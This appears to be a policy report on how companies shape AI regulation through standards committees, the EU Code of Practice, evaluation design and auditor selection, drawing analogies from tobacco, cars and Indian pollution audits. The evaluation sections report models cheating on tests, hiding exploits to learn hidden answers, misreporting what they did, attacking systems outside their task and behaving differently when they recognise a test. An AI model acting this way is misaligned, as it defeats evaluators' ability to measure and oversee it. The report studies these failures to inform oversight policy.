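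Companies also have text ready to submit. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standard-setting for a long time, said a draft often begins as an empty page with an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. The company that wrote a draft regulation for the EPA had the same advantage.

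Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the large companies are pushing for weak standards that regulators will find hard to enforce. Comments by the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, partly support this conclusion. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements, and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. He also said that standards tend to prescribe a process more than an outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce. For example, a company could follow every step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased system.

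To show that a standard is weak because companies preferred it that way, a researcher would have to compare the companies' submissions with successive drafts, which the committee's confidentiality rules prevent. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) explained that members could see a list of participants and their national bodies, but that data protection and copyright kept it from the public. That August it said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. These statements are compatible because a national body is not an employer, and together they suggest that even the Commission has no official record of who employs the people who write these standards.

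The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. Publishing affiliations would take little effort and would at least show when several delegates work for the same employer.

### Would funded seats help?

The usual proposal for balancing such a committee is to pay for civil society to take part. The EU already funds some organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting, and in 2026 CEN and CENELEC plan to get these organisations' experts appointed to technical groups on time. Because the working groups decide by consensus, one well-prepared expert who keeps objecting to a bad clause can sometimes stop it, even in a group with twenty company employees.

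A seat is of little use, though, if its occupant has no time to prepare. JTC 21 has five working groups. If each met for three hours a week, and each hour of meetings required an hour of reading, following all of them would take 30 hours a week. A single full-time expert could just about keep up but would have little time left to write alternative text or test whether a proposed method works. Microsoft's four employees could divide the groups among them. Ten full-time civil society experts at €120,000 each would cost €1.2 million a year, which seems cheap given that the rules cover a large part of the European AI market. Recruiting ten people with the right technical background may be harder than raising the money.

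Experts who depend on Commission grants may also hesitate to criticise the Commission. Extra seats help only when a decision reaches the whole group, so they would not have stopped Hardin, who answered the letter alone. In Carlon's case, requiring people to be members for longer before they could vote would have helped more than extra seats.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Companies can also benefit when a standard arrives late. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with another year for AI built into products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Harmonised standards were supposed to be ready well before then, but in late 2025 JTC 21 was still revising its delivery calendar, and ETUC reported that the committee would impose strict time limits on resolving comments.

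In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It argued that companies could not reasonably comply without the standards and other guidance. The amendment on AI entered into force in July 2026. It delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028.

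This gives companies on the committee that want the duties postponed an incentive to slow the work by submitting more comments and withholding consensus. A company that had already prepared for 2026, though, might have lost an advantage when the date moved. There is little public evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work, and the delay has simpler explanations. The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and replaced that request in 2025. It also asked a committee of technical experts to write standards for protecting fundamental rights, which harmonised standards had not covered before.

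Late standards did not force the EU to postpone the law. The duties do not legally depend on harmonised standards, and the Act lets the Commission write common specifications when adequate standards are missing. Writing them would have required technical staff and time that the Commission may not have had. Preparing such specifications early would still be worthwhile in future, because companies gain less from delaying a standard if they know the Commission's version would take its place.

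### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act provides for a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that can be used before harmonised standards are ready. Developers can sign and follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no formal presumption of compliance.

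Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, chaired the work on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. About a thousand people and organisations signed up to take part, and they could send written comments and attend large online meetings. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

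Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* mainly criticizes these workshops, arguing that big technology companies used their better access to weaken the rules. The Commission emphasizes that the experts were independent and that participation was broad. The chairs presented each draft as work in progress, open to comments from everyone, and named proportionality and consistency with international approaches among their guiding principles.

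These accounts differ more in how they interpret the facts than in the facts themselves. The process had a thousand participants, but a two-hour meeting with 250 people allows each of them less than 30 seconds, while a workshop with a dozen companies leaves time for real conversation. On the other hand, the developers are the ones who have to follow the Code, and the Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite them to take part in drawing it up, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Criticism of the unequal access therefore applies to the statute as well as to the officials who ran the workshops.

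The clearest change was to the treatment of discrimination. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues describe the Code as diluted at each stage until human rights protections became optional, but they cite this claim from elsewhere rather than comparing the drafts themselves. The final Code requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but each company decides whether it has found one.

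This change made the Code easier for companies to follow, and the order of events is consistent with successful lobbying. But the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too, so the drafters might have made the same change without any contact with companies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The long list of signatories could mean that the Code demands little of them, or that they prefer a predictable text to negotiating individually with the regulator. Meta's refusal suggests that at least Meta expected the Code to be a burden.

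### From company policy to law

Much of the Code's safety chapter resembles documents that signatories had already written, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these, each developer decides in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to assess whether their models had reached them, and to publish their safety frameworks. That November, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) suggested writing developers' commitments on testing into the EU's Code. The final Code requires signatories to write a safety framework, define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its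 risks acceptable. California's SB 53, which followed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess such thresholds. Within two years, a voluntary practice had become law in California and part of a code that developers use to comply with European law.

Basing rules on what companies already do gives legislators a tested starting point and brings companies that lag behind up to the same level. Suppose four of five developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. A law requiring these tests would make the fifth run them too and cost the others almost nothing. If the fifth is a small newcomer, the law would also raise costs for a competitor of the other four, even if nobody intended that.

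The same law does nothing about a danger that none of the five companies tests for. The companies chose their practices under commercial pressure, and a law based on those practices makes that choice the standard. It may also weaken the incentive to go further, because a developer that runs an additional test gets no legal credit and might discover something it would have to report. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm because the science of testing is still changing quickly, and they propose a permanent group of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

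Anthropic can also change its own policy. It originally promised to pause development if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

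The effect of such a revision on a developer's duties depends on how the law used the practice. The EU's Code has its own text, so signatories remain committed to going ahead only when they judge the risks acceptable, whatever is in their other policies, but they choose most of the criteria for that judgement. SB 53 instead requires a developer to follow the framework it has published. The developer can remove a promise from that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and from then on it only has to follow the weaker text. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California, so changing its main policy did not automatically change its duties there.

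The revision also matters for future laws. When Anthropic's policy contained the promise to pause, a legislator could defend a similar legal duty by pointing out that a leading developer had accepted it voluntarily. A company lobbying against that duty can now cite Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. But Anthropic's reason, that pausing alone would let competitors get ahead, is an argument for a legal duty, since a law could require every developer to pause under the same conditions.

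## Who designs the tests in an evaluation mandate

A safety framework may promise stronger safeguards once a model can help with cyberattacks, but someone must first test whether it can. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. In late 2024, Paskov and colleagues noted that no standards existed for doing this well.

An evaluation involves six decisions. The tester chooses a hazard, such as cyberattacks, and picks tasks that stand in for it. The tester also decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities and how to score the results. Someone must also set the score that counts as dangerous and decide what happens when a model reaches it. A company that controls just one of these decisions can sometimes determine the outcome, as companies in older industries found with much simpler products.

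### Cigarettes and cars

Cigarette packs in many countries used to show tar and nicotine figures that came from a smoking machine. The standard method of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes a 35 mL puff once a minute. Canada's health ministry uses a method that takes a 55 mL puff every 30 seconds, which draws about three times as much per minute. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* describes how the Canadian method also blocks the ventilation holes in the filter, which the ISO method leaves open. These holes let in air that dilutes the smoke, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers.

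Smokers also puff harder on weak cigarettes to get the nicotine they want. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in the urine of Japanese men. According to the packs, men who smoked the weakest cigarettes should have taken in one eleventh as much nicotine as men who smoked the strongest, but their cotinine level was more than half as high (535 against 1,010 nanograms per milligram of creatinine). *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* used a machine programmed to copy how individual people smoked Marlboros. Some of these puffing patterns produced more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide than even the Canadian settings.

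Many governments base their smoking-machine rules on the work of ISO's tobacco committee, according to *Analysis of crotonaldehyde puff-by-puff release in mainstream cigarette smoke*. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes how the tobacco industry tried to influence the global standards for measuring tar, including which machines to use. In 2001 the public health researchers Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used internal industry documents to trace much of the evidence behind these standards to CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies. The EU later capped tar at 10 mg per cigarette and required the ISO method for measuring it.

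This doesn't prove that the industry chose the settings to mislead people. The US Federal Trade Commission used much the same settings, and no single setting can match every smoker. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke*, which describes a World Health Organization proposal, points out that a test used to enforce a limit doesn't have to describe the smoke completely. But smokers took the number on the pack as a guide to what they inhaled, and manufacturers could lower that number by adding holes to the filter.

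European carmakers also learned to do well on a lenient test. Until 2017, a new car's official carbon dioxide figure came from a 20-minute laboratory test with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 km/h. Carmakers could legally start the test with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they measured. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars. It found that cars sold in 2001 emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, while those sold in 2017 emitted 39% more.

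Between those years, the average official emissions figure for new European cars fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30%. Once the gap between test and road results is included, average emissions fell from about 184 to 165 grams, or 10%. Some of the difference came from things the test left out, such as air conditioning, but much of it came from carmakers getting better at exploiting the test procedure, mostly by legal means.

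Volkswagen, by contrast, used illegal software. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect a laboratory test and fully switch on their nitrogen oxide controls only then. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Because the software concerned a different pollutant, it explains little of the gap in carbon dioxide. A better procedure can reduce legal exploitation of a test, but a regulator also needs ways to catch companies that cheat.

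From September 2017 the EU phased in a longer and faster laboratory test, with tighter rules on how carmakers prepare the car. The new test removed most of the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions, but the gap has started to widen again. The International Council on Clean Transportation put it at about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. For nitrogen oxides, the EU added a test on public roads, which is harder for software to recognise, but national governments agreed that cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this test.

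### Hazards and tasks

In AI, the developer usually decides which hazards to test for, within whatever list the law provides. Even outside testers have to be selective. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it concentrated on what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do, because it thought capability mattered more for catastrophic risk from current models. That judgement is reasonable, but another tester might have made a different one.

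The tasks are only proxies, because nobody can safely test directly whether a model could help start a pandemic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest flagship model, describes tests such as predicting how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein. A company could choose a proxy that measures the wrong skill, or one so hard that even a dangerous model fails.

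The choice of tests can affect even a simple comparison between two models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave Astra several tests of biological knowledge. On one, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had ever seen. On another it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a third it did worse, with 61.6% against 67.6%. OpenAI published all the results, but a company that wanted to show its new model was no more dangerous than the old one could report only the third.

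Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to identify "High" cybersecurity capability because its models had nearly reached the maximum score. It is considering retiring a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, on which Astra scored 48%, above the 36.4% that marks strong expert performance. Replacing a test that every new model passes makes sense, but if the developer chooses both the replacement and its pass mark, it can also decide when a result that used to count as a warning no longer does.

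### How hard the tester tries

A tester who makes little effort can make a capable model look weak. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how results depend on the number of tokens a model may use on each task. The institute estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

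If a law placed extra duties on models that could handle 8-hour tasks, a developer could avoid those duties by testing its model with a smaller token budget. The developer might also have an honest reason for choosing a smaller budget, since long tests are expensive. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with how long the task takes a human, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

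A larger budget doesn't always raise scores. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A law that set one budget for all tests would therefore waste money on some and miss abilities on others. AISI tests at several budgets and checks whether the score is still rising at the largest. A rule could require that without setting a specific budget, though the government would have to say how small the gains must be before the developer can stop.

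Safeguards also complicate testing, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may seem not to know the answers. Astra scored 48% on the laboratory troubleshooting test, and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The higher figure is closer to what someone could get after removing the safeguards. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 because Meta checked whether the model agreed to harmful requests but didn't account for users cheaply retraining it to drop its refusals.

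### Three scores for one model

METR (2026) showed how much can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

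| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A smaller example shows why the three rules give different results. Say a model attempts 20 tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails the other 6. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% (6 of 20). If the tester leaves out the 8 tasks it cheated on, the rate is 50% (6 of 12). If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% (14 of 20). METR's estimates are even further apart because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating its time horizon.

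METR, the outside tester, did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but to do so it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

A law might require developers to measure the time horizon of each new model and add safeguards above 40 hours, but not say how to score cheating. A developer could in good faith use the 11.3-hour figure, which follows METR's usual rule, and avoid the safeguards. Under either of the other rules, the same test results would put the model above the limit. Such a law would require the test but let the developer decide, by choosing the scoring rule, whether the safeguards apply.

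The right scoring rule depends on what lawmakers want to find out. Cheating should count as failure if they want to know whether a model can finish a long software project as instructed. But if they are worried that it could break into computer systems, some kinds of cheating are evidence of that ability. For example, METR saw one model hide exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The law could leave the details to an agency that updates them, but require developers to commit to a scoring rule before they see any results and to report what the scores would have been under the other rules.

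Any such rule also needs a way to detect cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts by every model it analysed. The rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, since the institute's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models is not enough, because they didn't reliably admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. A developer that relied on its model's own account would underreport cheating and, if it counted undetected cheating as success, overstate the model's ability.

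### Limits that companies set for themselves

OpenAI decides which risks require extra precautions under its Preparedness Framework. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI does not give a number for "many", so its staff have considerable room for judgement.

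In this case, OpenAI used its discretion to reach a conclusion against its own commercial interest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, the first time the company had placed a model there. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that took control outside the browser. It had done something similar in an operating system.

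OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring that can stop a customer's task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that always scored itself leniently would have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems, and avoided these delays, restrictions and interruptions.

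OpenAI may have had other reasons for the decision. Being the first to build such a powerful model may impress customers and investors. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Astra was not involved, but a lenient judgement so soon afterwards would have been risky. These motives can explain why OpenAI was strict, but they do not show that the result was wrong. They are also reasons to doubt that every developer would be as strict when under less scrutiny.

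OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, soon after the designation, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI had itself written the limit, decided that the model crossed it, and approved the safeguards. An independent body might have reached the same conclusions, but the framework did not require OpenAI to consult one.

In biology, OpenAI's limits are numerical but provisional. OpenAI used four tests for Critical capability, and Astra scored below the limit on each. On one, which asks a model to predict whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600. It would have crossed a limit of 0.5. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 against a limit of 0.60, so a small change to that limit would not have changed the result. OpenAI says the limits are difficult to set, which seems honest. It based most of them on internal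 discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so a regulator who wanted to challenge the 0.600 limit would have little evidence to use.

### Tests by government institutes

The main American government tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and CAISI can test them in classified settings. CAISI does not set binding limits, and NIST describes its agreements with developers as supporting "voluntary product improvements". The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand safeguards or take a model off the market.

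The British institute's work on Astra shows how a second tester can add to a developer's own testing. OpenAI had built tests based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the system in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to respect its restrictions.

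The institute designed a different simulation, in which Astra faced a hard cybersecurity task and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

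Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the model different incentives to misbehave. OpenAI reasonably tested for a failure it had just been working to fix, while the institute looked for a related failure in other situations. A law that relied only on the developer's test would have missed that related failure. OpenAI did include the institute's early findings in its system card, even though they made its model look worse.

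It is unclear how Astra would behave outside a simulation. Models may act differently when they recognise a test, and Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw Astra do this so often that it did not treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. Volkswagen had to write software to recognise a test, but a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it. A good score is then weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, whoever designed the test.

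Secret tests designed by a government would at least make it harder for developers to prepare a model for particular tasks. Developers can do this by accident when the tasks are public. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A government could also build tests from recent flaws, but keep the tasks secret from the developer and refresh them regularly.

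No institute can test a model properly without the developer's help. The British institute, AISI, can switch off developers' filters because it is, in its own words, a "trusted testing partner". Apollo had only three days to test Astra and had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for comparison. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its software, and an outsider without such advice might underestimate the model. An institute that depends on this help has some reason not to annoy the companies that provide it.

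Developers also find mistakes in tests. While using a public benchmark for finding software flaws, OpenAI noticed that the automatic grader could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, and suggested a fix to the maintainers. A company might prefer corrections that suit it, but others can check them if the test is public. Errors in a secret test could last for years. They could also matter a lot, since AISI reported that a joint exercise between several countries' institutes started from the finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

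Government testers can cause harm too. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the British institute's routine cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. It disclosed the incident. More testing by governments would mean more tests of this kind.

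A sensible compromise would be to keep the tasks secret but publish the rest of the method, including the hazard, the rule for choosing a token budget, the scoring rule and the limit. The institute could release old tasks once it had replaced them, so others could check them for errors. Developers would advise on how to get the best performance from their models, but would not choose the tasks or see them in advance.

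This would work only if the institute had a legal right to access the model, including a version without safeguards. The EU's AI Act already lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. CAISI's access depends on agreements with developers, and a company that expects a bad result could decline to renew one.

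## Who chooses and pays the auditors

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a company's compliance or claims, regardless of who pays it. Usually the company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the following year, so the auditor has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. A developer that stops giving a government institute access to its models can still hire such an auditor.

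Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one AI developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If the auditor lost the client for reporting that the developer breaks its own safety rules, it would lose $2 million. If a false report had a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make honest reporting more profitable. With a 20% chance of discovery, the threshold would fall to $10 million. If someone else assigned the auditor its clients without regard to its findings, it would lose no income by reporting honestly.

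Many auditors are honest anyway, and a firm known for worthless reports may lose business. But a client that wants a clean report will look for an auditor known to give them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the clearest evidence on this problem. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator.

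The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

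In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

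Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the colleges' repeat readings found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this to about 5%.

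Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The improvement was also incomplete, because auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Extremely high readings at a few comparison plants account for part of the result, and limiting the influence of such readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme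 readings were genuine because those plants had records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, since the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and did not necessarily get below the limit. Those plants had good reason to act because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants studied.

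Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which is some evidence that those payments helped. The researchers argue that the reforms depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work if they were not assigned at random.

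The result may not carry over fully to AI. A college could check an audit by taking another sample from the same outlet within days, but an auditor's judgment of whether a developer followed its safety framework may be harder to check. Still, the experiment shows that certifying auditors and limiting their terms, as Gujarat already did, can achieve very little while the client chooses and pays the auditor.

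### Bond ratings and the 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on these ratings, but the company that issues the debt usually pays for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake. That agency might know more about the issuers because it works for them, but that wouldn't easily explain why the gap depended on its potential earnings.

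In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's surveillance staff, who monitored existing ratings, made more accurate judgements than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two groups' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Because the agency had staff who could assess the risk better, its mistakes were not due only to a lack of expertise.

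Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, add that the law deliberately protected the rating agencies from liability for their errors, and that the government did not formally oversee them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a bad rating, but issuers could still take their next bond to another agency.

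The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these employees itself, but by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed its own. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a new flight-control system pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

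The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying that system to Boeing. A 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control system. Better-protected checkers might have missed the problem too if colleagues had misled them. Hadfield and Clark put much of the blame on the FAA's oversight, which they call grossly underfunded and which government inspectors had repeatedly criticised before the crashes.

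### Audits in the new AI laws

The cases of Gujarat and the rating agencies suggest that an audit law should be judged partly by who appoints and pays the auditor. The auditor also needs guaranteed access, because it can't assess what the company hides. Someone with power over the company has to see the report, as Gujarat's regulator did. The law should also settle who licenses auditors and who is liable if an audit is wrong or never takes place.

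Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California and New York, the other two states with frontier AI laws, do not require such audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, a year after most of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

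The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. This presumably bars the auditor from owning the developer's shares, but it can hardly bar the auditor from accepting a fee for the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the results. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for record keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

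In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework that the developer wrote, whereas auditors in Gujarat compared pollution with a limit set by the state. An Illinois developer whose framework requires little could therefore pass even an honest audit.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work.

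SB 813 accredits auditors, but its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that developers don't have to hire one or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An accredited auditor must report to the state each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any particular company.

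The law lets an auditor charge the company it assesses at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Like the agreement with the rating agencies, this solves only part of the problem. The developer must pay for an unfavourable report, but it can hire a different auditor next time.

### How SB 813 changed

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early draft of the bill that offered developers more, because certification might have protected them from liability in lawsuits over certified models. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a similar trade, in which developers who opted in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813.

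Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, but also a reason to seek lenient auditors. If a certificate blocks a $100 million lawsuit, a developer will pay a lot to get one and will avoid auditors who might refuse. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against auditors lowering their standards to win clients. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case, so developers have less incentive to get an audit or to shop for an easy one.

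By January 2026 the bill included a new state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The June draft gave two of the commission's seven seats to AI businesses, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that AI safety groups supported this draft and technology trade associations opposed it.

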